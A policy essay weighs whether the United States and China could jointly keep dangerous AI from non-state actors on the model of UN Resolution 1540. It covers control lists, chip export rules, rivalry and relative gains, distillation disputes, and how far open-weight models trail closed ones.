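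Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, compare the two superpowers to members of a cartel. Companies in a cartel all gain from high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Each superpower was likewise better off if few countries had nuclear weapons, but might have gained an advantage by letting its own allies have them while its rival did not. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of historians' reviews, report that on this account the superpowers colluded to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid exploitation by each other. Their motive came from early experience, when allies' acquisition of the bomb disrupted relations within the alliances.

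However, coercion takes a lot of resources, and two superpowers cannot coerce everybody. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could enforce the rule only because most states complied voluntarily under a "grand bargain", which left few holdouts to deal with. Hal Brands, one of the reviewers, explains that so many complied because a country can more easily do without the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting one.

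Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against the history of the treaty's negotiation and enforcement and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. More than thirty states have explored nuclear weapons and nine have them today, though these numbers alone are not enough to tell how many states the treaty stopped.

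The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, is more sceptical. He thinks the superpowers reached agreement because each could by then destroy the other, and because the Soviet Union was worried about a nuclear West Germany. In his view, both governments put their wider strategy first whenever it clashed with non-proliferation. For example, Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

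The precedent also concerns states, many of them allies, whereas the AI duty would concern small actors. In some ways that makes the AI case easier. Washington strained relations with friendly governments when it pressured them, but acting against a terrorist group usually disrupts no alliance. However, the superpowers relied mainly on promises and threats to governments, and these have little effect on terrorists. The United States and China could still use promises and threats to make other governments pass laws and police their own territory, which is the part of Resolution 1540 that states are under the least pressure to carry out.

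Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this sort of collusion would work as well in a world with more than two great powers. That seems right for nuclear weapons. But AI is concentrated in two countries, and while that lasts, the present resembles the Cold War more than it otherwise would.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention another precedent that is in some respects closer. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia contain its poorly secured uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Washington did this to protect itself, because a thief could have sold the material to anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if the United States treated AI chips with similar care, China might do the same. But Russia in the 1990s was short of money and let a former enemy help guard its stockpiles. It is harder to imagine China giving American officials that kind of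 access to its datacentres.

### From two countries to many

Chan proposes three steps the United States and China could take now. The first is a common set of safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on the information they give users about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The guidelines are meant to prevent security arbitrage between AI systems, in which a group that can't get instructions for culturing a pathogen from one country's chatbot quickly switches to the other's.

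Second, the two countries could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI: what they asked, how the model responded, how they behaved and who they probably were. Someone might ask an American model how to obtain a dangerous strain and a Chinese model how to spread it, so neither company would see the whole plan. Chan notes that the countries have cooperated before, to a limited degree, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

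His third proposal is a hotline through which each government could tell the other that it was not behind an attack. This looks the easiest to set up, since neither side has to change its laws or vouch for the other's police. It is also the least ambitious, because it helps only once an attack is under way.

Qi would start small as well, with parallel safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, limited exchanges between regulators, and joint discussion of hypothetical crises. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, supports Chan's ideas but expects AI and biology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, because computers and biological laboratories don't occupy the kind of large, distinctive sites that help nuclear inspectors. He doubts such measures will be enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose.

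All three of Chan's proposals are bilateral agreements between China and the United States, and a group shut out of both countries can go to a third. Zheng therefore calls cooperation between the two necessary but far from sufficient. He credits the nuclear order with keeping weapons from non-State actors in three ways: it controlled critical materials, made governments responsible for the companies and people under their jurisdiction, and established that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He doesn't think governments can simply apply this system to AI, because the technology is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. He would focus on the most catastrophic uses rather than broadly deny access to technology.

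Zheng's plan begins with regular official talks. The two countries would then agree on "red lines" and promote them in regional and global forums. Finally, they would work through the United Nations to clarify what each state must do to prevent misuse, which comes close to a Resolution 1540 for AI. But in 2004 the permanent members drafted a text among themselves and bound every state within months. Zheng's gradual route would avoid much of the resentment this caused, since governments could join a consensus instead of being ordered to comply. However, small actors could still use the least regulated country until it agreed.

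### What the present resolution already covers

Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but it covers some uses of it. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an autonomous AI system counts as a "means of delivery" if it is designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A drone with software built to spray nerve agent would qualify. She writes that dual-use AI, which has both civilian and harmful applications, seems to fall outside the resolution, and she wants the Security Council to widen the resolution's scope. Two later resolutions, 2325 (2016) and 2663 (2022), express concern that states and non-state actors could exploit rapid advances in science and technology, but neither makes AI a controlled item.

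Punzi's reading of dual-use AI is probably too narrow. The resolution also covers "related materials", which include technology on national control lists, and many items on those lists are dual-use, such as the pump in the earlier example. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI usually becomes subject to export controls when it is used with something already on a list. Kim imagines an engineer who uses ordinary fault-detection techniques to write software that monitors machinery for producing controlled materials. The techniques are common in civilian work, but the software could need a licence.

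The resolution's criminal provisions apply regardless of the tool used. Paragraph 2 already requires every state to punish anyone who tries to make a biological weapon, including someone who uses a chatbot to do so.

Resolution 1540 does not require a company to protect the weights of a general-purpose model, even one that could help design a pathogen, unless a government has found a way to put it on a control list. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks unless they serve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also does not cover AI-guided weapons that carry ordinary explosives, which are Nicolini's main concern in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*. She cites the use of autonomous drones in Libya in 2020 and proposes either updating the text of Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate UN resolution on emerging technologies.

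A separate resolution on AI looks cleaner than stretching Resolution 1540, which depends throughout on the phrase "nuclear, chemical or biological weapons". Broadening that phrase could extend the resolution far beyond its current scope. Punzi, for instance, discusses the idea that AI-generated propaganda might amount to a weapon of mass destruction. If the Council accepted that, every state would have an international duty to criminalise some forms of political speech, and many would welcome it. Some people would rather make the existing rules work first. VCDNP's *UNSCR 1540*, from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, mentions AI among the new threats and calls for all states to carry out the existing resolution.

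### A reconstruction, clause by clause

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the nearest published text, but it is meant to stop the parties' own programmes. The text below is a reconstruction of how Resolution 1540 might read for AI, not an official proposal. A "listed" model or computing cluster is one on an agreed control list because it could greatly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or disable critical infrastructure.

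1. **No support.** States shall not support non-State actors that try to obtain or use a listed model or cluster for an attack.
2. **Criminal prohibition.** States shall make it a crime for non-State actors to do this, to attempt it, or to assist or finance it.
3. **Security.** States shall require anyone who holds the weights of a listed model to account for every copy and protect it, and anyone who runs a listed cluster to secure it and know who uses it.
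4. **Export control.** States shall license the transfer of listed weights and chips to other countries, including resale, transit and remote access, and shall check the final user.
5. **Reporting.** States shall report to a committee of the Security Council on the laws they have passed and how they enforce them.
6. **Assistance.** States that can help others to meet these duties should do so on request.

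The first clause needs the least adaptation, but the second has to be narrower than the original. Resolution 1540 prohibits non-State actors even from possessing a nuclear or chemical weapon, which is simple because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own one. People use AI models lawfully every day. A model is more like a pump that can be used to make nerve agent than like the nerve agent itself, so the crime has to depend on the user's intent, and prevention has to rely mainly on the clauses on security and export.

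Those clauses were written for physical goods that are stored or shipped. A plant can account for its uranium by weighing it, but an AI company would have to log each copy of a model's weights and each person with access to them. Export control also has to cover cases in which no goods move. Kim points out that someone can develop AI for a weapons programme on a cloud service, using the latest chips without importing any. If a group in one country rented chips in a second country through a reseller in a third, customs officers in all three could do their jobs properly and never learn of it. This is why the fourth clause mentions remote access.

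The fifth clause would be easy to copy, but it would be of little use if the committee only counted laws, as the 1540 Committee largely does in its matrices. Chan's proposal to share information about real attempts at misuse would improve it. Other governments can learn from the national reports to the 1540 Committee that a country has a law against brokering, but seldom that a particular broker has started making unusual inquiries.

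Assistance may matter more than the drafting suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a biosecurity organisation's estimate that 94% of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research. Such a country is unlikely to have officials who can judge whether a datacentre operator knows its customers. Qi wants the United States and China to cooperate in building this capacity in poorer countries without excluding them from the technology. The offer could include access to AI services, as the nuclear treaty included access to civilian nuclear energy.

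Paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540 has no obvious counterpart for AI. It protects the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, which already placed duties on governments, and the resolution extended that existing set of rules to private persons. AI has no equivalent treaties, so the Security Council would be telling every country to police its citizens while the leading powers accepted no limits of their own. Those powers would presumably want a clause stating explicitly that they had accepted none. India complained in 2004 that the Council meant both to write the rules and to supervise them, and that complaint would have more force against an AI resolution.

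### What goes on the control list

The first four clauses depend on a control list, which would be hard to write. Kim gives the example of controls the US government introduced in 2020 on software that analyses geospatial imagery. One criterion was that the software used a "deep convolutional neural network" to recognise objects. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that this only described a common technique for classifying images. A list based on techniques would cover ride-hailing apps as well as software used to design weapons.

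Regulators could list models by the amount of computing power used to train them, an objective figure that companies can calculate. Scher and colleagues use it for their thresholds, but they warn that better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of computing power can achieve. A threshold that covers only dangerous models this year will miss some next year. It can also cover a great many models at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computing power at which they would ban training, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Anyone could download both models in 2025.

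The remaining option is to list models by what they can do, such as matching an expert virologist. This is closest to the danger, so it seems the best basis, but governments would have to agree on a test and on who runs it. A model can also change after it passes. Kim cites researchers who took a surveillance system trained on ordinary daytime pictures and adapted it to work at night, using only infrared images. Someone could likewise adapt a harmless model to a harmful purpose for much less than it cost to train.

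Any list would also need frequent updates, which can be hard to agree on. Observers generally regard the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, as very successful, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. But it takes decisions by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to its lists. A delay of a year or two might be tolerable for machine tools, but it could make an AI list useless.

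Kim expects a further problem if the lists are poor. Export officials normally consider the item, its destination, its stated use and its user. But AI is hard to define, its destination matters less because software travels over the internet, and the buyer can retrain a model for a different use. Officials would then have to judge mainly by the user. Governments agree about the best-known terrorist organisations, but their judgments of other buyers often follow their foreign policy. A country whose university or company is refused a licence may conclude that the exporter sees the whole country as a rival. Kim therefore warns that controls meant for non-State actors could gradually become controls on states.

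### When the developer is a non-State actor

Under the 2004 definition, a non-State actor is anyone acting without a state's lawful authority. This works well in the nuclear field, because governments run or license nearly everything important there. In AI, however, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that non-state actors are carrying out most of the projects that resemble the Manhattan Project. If the Council copied the definition, a leading AI company that trained a listed model without a government licence would be a non-State actor.

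A government could solve this by declaring that all its companies have lawful authority to develop AI. That would satisfy the definition but defeat its purpose, because the declaration would cover reckless companies as well as careful ones. The drafters could instead limit the term "non-state actor" to people who intend an attack, but that would leave out a company whose poor security let a terrorist copy the weights.

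Licensing seems the most workable answer. A company would act under lawful authority as long as it met conditions on matters such as security and the release of weights. An employee who copied the weights to sell them would step outside that authority and rightly become a non-State actor. But all countries would have to set the same conditions. Otherwise, one government could license a company to publish a model that can design pathogens, and no non-State actor would have broken any rule until someone used the model.

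Common conditions weaken the premise that joint policing leaves national programmes alone. The American and Chinese programmes consist largely of what these companies do, so an international rule on how companies guard and release their models also constrains the two leading powers. They might still accept it, because a duty to secure model weights is much lighter than a duty to stop training. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the role of companies makes cooperation more feasible than it was for nuclear weapons, since the law binds companies more tightly than treaties bind states. But they also expect governments to notice how far they lag behind the companies and try to catch up. A government that disliked the conditions could take over its leading laboratory, which would then no longer be a non-State actor.

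## The case that rivalry defeats joint policing

Two governments can both fear terrorists with AI and still fail to act together, because each also worries about the other. On the second view, this will happen between the United States and China. Rivalry could defeat joint policing in at least five ways, and events in 2026 provide some evidence for each.

### When the rival gains more

A rule that makes two countries safer may help one more than the other. Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that this can be enough to stop them from agreeing to it. He was defending realism, the school of international relations that starts from the premise that no authority exists above states. As Lieshout (1992) summarises the argument in *Neo-institutional realism*, nobody can make states keep their promises, so each state worries about its position relative to the others and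 will turn down even a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more.

Grieco also put this into a formula. If a state gains V from an agreement and its partner gains W, the agreement is worth V − k(W − V) to that state, where k measures how much it minds the gap. The state accepts if that value is above zero. The table applies the formula to two states, A and B, that are considering a joint policing rule, using invented numbers for their gains relative to having no rule.

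| Version of the rule | A's gain | B's gain | Worth to A if k = 0.5 | Worth to A if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B gains more | 4 | 10 | 1 | −2 |
| B gains more, but the rule also removes a danger worth 6 to each | 10 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| B gains more, but pays A compensation of 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

B accepts every version, since it never gains less than A. A refuses only in the second row, and only if k is above two thirds, even though the rule would have made it safer.

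The third row shows how a shared threat can save an agreement. A pathogen that would kill people in both countries adds the same amount to each country's gain, so the gap stays at 6 while A has more to lose by refusing. A bigger threat doesn't always help, though. If it doubled both gains in the second row, to 8 and 20, the gap would also double, to 12, and at k = 1 the rule would be worth −4 to A instead of −2.

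Lieshout's main objection to Grieco is similar. He argues that a state should compare an agreement with what will happen otherwise, and that it will join an alliance even if its partner gains far more when the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. He also shows that Grieco's formula gives less weight to relative gains than Grieco's own words suggest. If k is 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 still accepts, because 25 − 0.7 × 35 is 0.5, which is still above zero.

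Much therefore depends on k, a government's concern for relative gains, which need not be fixed. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traces this concern to the constraints states face. The same two governments might barely notice unequal gains from a fisheries agreement but refuse to accept them in military AI.

Snidal (1991) found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concerns about relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less among several. This is a problem for joint policing of AI because the technology is concentrated in two countries. Few governments have to agree, but each has one obvious rival to measure itself against.

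Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less outside a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does. Policing terrorists at home mostly isn't such a dilemma, since a government that neglects it usually endangers its own people as well. Relative gains are probably a greater obstacle to the parts of a policing duty that affect the rivals' competition, such as controls on chips.

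### Controls that also slow a competitor

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the most advanced American chips could often rent them in a data centre abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the amount at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also applies if someone else uses the chips to train a model and then supplies it to such a company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License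 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The licence requirement depends on where the customer comes from, regardless of what it plans to do. It covers a Chinese carmaker that wants to rent 400 chips to train a driving system, but not a front company that a terrorist group has registered in Europe, although other laws might apply to that company. Yet many of the rule's procedures would suit joint policing well. The Commerce Department expects data centres to check who owns their customers, even through intermediaries, and a supplier must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

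American supporters of the rule give both reasons. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as a way to keep sensitive chips out of the wrong hands and to protect America's lead in AI. China's government responded to the second reason. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, in the state-run Global Times, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who called the rule "economic coercion" and said it unreasonably suppressed China's high-tech industries.

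China has a lot to lose. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had made that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. It also describes a tacit bargain that the rule put at risk, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told the newspaper that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan. If Washington proposed worldwide chip licensing as a counterterrorism measure, Chinese officials would probably see it, with some justification, as the November rule under another name.

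American suspicion of China's open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, is a similar obstacle. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, warns that at least seven Chinese developers publish powerful models in this way. It cites a US government evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. (That evaluation dates from September 2025, so the models are old by now.)

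A joint policing duty would exist to deal with models that anyone can download and that obey malicious instructions. CNAS, however, treats such a model as part of a Chinese threat, alongside censorship and China's industrial dominance. None of its six recommendations, which include faster American assessments of Chinese models and monthly meetings with allies, involves working with Beijing.

Governments could answer some of this suspicion by writing rules about conduct instead of nationality. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, suggests regulating access to a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks crosses some threshold. The provider would have to verify its users' identities and monitor what they did. OpenAI and Anthropic already run similar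 programmes. China and the United States could adopt the same text without having to name each other.

This seems a good answer for AI services, but it does not resolve the chip dispute. Reddy also concedes that nobody can monitor or revoke the use of an open-weight model.

### What shared information gives away

Sharing information about attempted misuse, as Chan proposed, could give away secrets. Suppose an American company catches a group asking its model how to culture a pathogen. A useful warning to Beijing would include the prompts, but any that worked would also show Beijing how to get past the model's safeguards. If some of the information came from an informant, a detailed warning could expose that person.

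American agencies also believe that Chinese companies are already collecting the outputs of American models on a large scale. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six companies of "malicious" distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

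Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the six companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since 2024. According to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026), the agencies also said the extraction happened "likely with Chinese government awareness" and strengthened China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks.

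China denied it. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and asked the United States to stop "making false accusations and smearing China".

Some caution about the accusation is reasonable. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. The claim about Beijing's knowledge is a judgement, qualified by the word "likely". The timing was also political, since the advisory came out shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that President Trump was then preparing to go to Beijing.

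But Washington's belief is enough to obstruct information sharing, whether or not the accusation is fair. An official who thinks Chinese companies harvest model outputs will be reluctant to send Beijing a model's most dangerous answers, or to explain how American companies recognise abusive accounts, since a distiller could use the explanation to avoid detection.

Arms control has long had a version of this problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined this tradeoff for 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception*, asking how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology.

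Civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a nuclear site learn little about anything else. States could therefore tolerate inspections. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to tell apart from civilian technology, but they are in use almost everywhere, so inspections could reveal much more. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found that arms control had failed for almost every technology in it. AI looks like another case, because the same model can serve a hospital and an army, perhaps from the same data centre.

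These findings are about limits on states' own weapons, however, and joint policing requires less, since neither government has to count the other's models. A warning can also omit sensitive details and give only a suspect's name or a suspicious order for synthetic DNA, which is enough for police to start investigating. In September, Washington proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that this system would not require strategic trust, only the recognition that both countries are vulnerable.

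A channel may still go unused. According to the same article, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. And a warning that doesn't explain how someone got past a safeguard helps the police more than it helps AI companies, which need that information to repair the safeguard.

### Groups a government would rather keep

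A government that promises to stop private hackers also gives up the chance to use them. Resolution 1540 required states to give up little, because the only groups it barred them from supporting were those seeking weapons of mass destruction. A duty on AI that included cyberattacks would restrict private hacking that intelligence services value.

In April 2026 CISA and agencies in several allied countries warned about state-sponsored Chinese groups, including Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, that hide behind networks of hijacked home and office devices. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes the warning's description of this method as "low-cost, low-risk, deniable". One such network had infected more than 200,000 devices. This is fair evidence that governments value deniability, but weaker evidence that they use proxies, since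 a state-sponsored group may consist of officials. The United States has also used proxies, arming Afghan guerrillas against Soviet forces in the 1980s.

The dispute over distillation shows how hard it would be to agree on who is a proxy. If Beijing knew what the six companies were doing and let them continue, they come close to the definition, although they are also ordinary businesses with customers and shareholders. CNAS says that the Chinese Communist Party collapses the boundaries between the state, the military and the private sector. An American official who accepts this can hardly call a Chinese company a "non-State actor", and will treat any company's breach as Beijing's. Beijing would answer that the company had acted alone, as Khan said he had.

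A proxy's value to a government depends on whether the government can control what it does. A government may want hackers who steal designs, but it has little use for a group that releases a pathogen. A duty confined to biological weapons would therefore deprive governments of few useful proxies. Reddy thinks Washington and Beijing would both like powerful tools for cyber operations, and neither wants malicious actors in general to have them. If the duty covered hacking as well, governments might accept it and then overlook the groups that worked for them.

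### Who sets the terms

Any list of controlled AI will favour someone. For example, a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, even with the same wording for everyone, because Chinese companies rely more on open weights to compete. Chinese developers give their weights away and sell access cheaply, while the leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them. CNAS describes a burst of new Chinese systems around the Lunar New Year of 2026, all with open weights and much cheaper to use than their American equivalents.

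The Straits Times reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told the newspaper that China sees a "zero sum" attitude in Washington, where officials hope to widen the gap. Some Americans who want AI to slow down also want their country to stay ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on 12 September in an essay that also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. A trailing state can reasonably expect a leading state with such fears to write rules that preserve its lead.

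An agreement is harder to reach when it is expected to last. If an AI resolution were as permanent as Resolution 1540, both countries would have to live with its terms for decades, so each would have a reason to hold out for better ones. The country ahead in AI may hope to widen its lead in two years, while its rival may hope to catch up, so both may see an advantage in waiting.

CNAS argues that officials should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. Although CNAS does not intend it this way, the same principle offers part of an answer, because it could make a joint rule more even-handed. A threshold set at the ability of an expert virologist would apply first to whichever country reached it first, presumably the leader, and the other country could keep catching up in everything else.

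This deals with the fear of being held back better than it deals with open weights, since American companies mostly don't publish the weights of their best models anyway. But China may be moving toward closing its best models for its own reasons. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed with companies whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. If they do, Chinese companies would give up less under a ban on publishing dangerous weights.

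### Settled and unsettled rank

The five permanent members had little of this to worry about in 2004, since Resolution 1540 left their nuclear arsenals alone. A duty to guard uranium or license pump exports could not change their positions relative to one another. In Grieco's formula, the gap between their gains was close to zero, so the size of k hardly mattered. Delay did not matter much either, because a hold-up at customs would not threaten France's status as a nuclear power.

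The ranking of powers in AI is still unsettled. A company that cannot get chips this year may have a weaker model next year, and if AI speeds up AI research, a short delay could grow into a long one. Governments that believe this will watch most closely how they compare with rivals in chips, model weights and skilled researchers, which a policing duty would regulate. The United States and China therefore have more reason than the Security Council's permanent members had in 2004 to refuse a rule that helps a rival, even if they fear terrorists just as much.

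The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that rivals can cooperate while the contest between them is undecided. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while the Soviet Union was still building its arsenal towards the American level. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, concludes from a wider range of cases that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

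Nuti, though, explained the treaty by pointing out that each superpower could already destroy the other. A few hundred more warheads did little to change that. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point, at which a country's systems are good enough that it can stop worrying about its rival's next model. Until both governments think they have reached one, joint policing probably has its best chance in areas that affect the race least, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, where lax screening wouldn't help either country build a better model.

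## The case that AI cannot be controlled as weapons materials are

On the third view, the United States and China would fail to keep dangerous AI from small actors even if they trusted each other completely. Resolution 1540 relies on weapons needing materials that someone has to make, store and ship, which gives governments places to send guards and inspectors. A trained AI model is a file, and people who hold this view doubt that any government can keep a useful file from everyone who might misuse it.

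Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled on 16 July 2026, illustrates how easily an advanced AI model could be moved. Within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), it had displaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the model would fit on a portable hard drive as 2.8 terabytes of data, and a gigabit internet connection could transfer it in a little over six hours.

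### From uranium to model weights

Resolution 1540 already covers fissile material, pathogens and toxic chemicals. The table compares them with AI chips and model weights on five properties that affect how easily a government can control them.

| Item | Scarcity | Cost of copying | Visibility | Lawful uses | Can anyone reverse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Very scarce; few countries can make it | Nobody can copy it; each kilogram needs enrichment or a reactor | High; production plants are large and distinctive | Few, mainly reactor fuel and research | Partly; police can recover stolen material, and it does not multiply |
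| Pathogens | Many occur in nature | Low for a trained person with a sample | Low; a small laboratory looks like any other | Medicine, vaccines and research | No, though health services can contain some outbreaks |
| Toxic chemicals | Many ingredients are common in industry | Nobody can copy them; each batch needs more ingredients | Moderate; factories and bulk orders leave traces | Very many, from pesticides to plastics | Not after dispersal, but officials can destroy remaining stocks |
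| AI chips | Scarce; few companies can make the best ones | Very high; each new chip needs an advanced factory | High in a large datacentre, low for a handful | Nearly all uses | Largely; officials can seize chips, and suppliers could build in ways to disable them |
| Model weights | Scarce until someone publishes or leaks them | Almost nothing | Almost none | Nearly all uses | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues base their plan on the considerable similarities between chips and fissile material, but a chip is more like an enrichment centrifuge than like uranium. Making a powerful model takes a great many chips, running one takes far fewer, and the finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Theft is also harder to notice. Inspectors measure fissile material before and after it is moved, so a theft shows up as a shortfall, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the originals in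 place.

In his reply to Chan, Zheng doubted that nuclear controls would carry over to AI. He also points out that counterterrorism officers traditionally watch physical materials, money and hierarchical networks. A group that uses AI can expand its operations without recruiting many more people, so officers have less to watch. Zheng's argument is strong for model weights but weaker for chips, which are physical goods made in a small number of factories.

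O'Hanlon contrasts both computers and biological laboratories with nuclear sites, which complicates the third view. The Security Council still included biological weapons in Resolution 1540, requiring every government to secure materials that in some cases grow in soil or sick animals. AI differs in degree from what the resolution already covers, and if the lack of a physical chokepoint made such a duty pointless, the biological part of the resolution would have been pointless from the start.

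The difference in degree still matters, because a published model is easier to use than a pathogen. A user only has to download the model and find a computer that can run it. Using a pathogen requires getting a sample, keeping it alive, growing enough of it and spreading it, which proved too much for Aum Shinrikyo.

The third view is strongest for hacking and weakest for biological weapons, where a government that has lost control of the weights can still control some of the materials. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen does not supply the pathogen, so police and laboratories still have a chance to stop the user. O'Hanlon suggests screening people who seek advanced tools for making DNA, which would work whichever model had advised them. A cyberattack offers no equivalent chance, because the model can write the harmful code and deliver it through the same internet connection.

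### How far open-weight models trail

Whether guarding closed models keeps dangerous abilities from small actors depends largely on how soon somebody else publishes a comparable open-weight model.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the world's leading model by an average of four months. It combined the results of many tests into one score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

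That standard is generous, and when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also gives two reasons its estimate may be low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. Closed laboratories also sometimes hold back their most capable models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

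A general score is weak evidence about any particular danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives better evidence about hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

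AISI also tested whether models could attack a simulated company network on their own. The attack had 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the live defenders that a well-protected company would have. Overall, the lag behind closed models was four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025.

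The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, using a different set of tests and a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Two of those, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make similar advances. About half a year is a fair working estimate of the lag in cyber abilities.

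### Why publication decides so much

Suppose that in January the United States and China agree to guard every closed model that can carry out some dangerous kind of cyberattack, and no terrorist steals one or gets around its safeguards. But the agreement has no rule on publication, and in July a company publishes an open-weight model that can do the same thing, so the agreement has delayed terrorists' access by only about six months.

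If they also ban publishing model weights, small actors have to wait until someone steals a copy or a developer outside the agreement builds an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer is a couple of years behind, which gives a rough idea of how long that could take. The ban on open weights accounts for almost all of the difference between a delay of months and one of years.

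Such a rule also has to be in place before a developer publishes a model's weights. The company that runs a closed model can monitor what people ask, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, since people can copy the model, strip out its safeguards and run it on private machines. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says that withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect because copies would remain online. Regulators therefore could not undo a mistaken approval as they can by closing a chemical plant.

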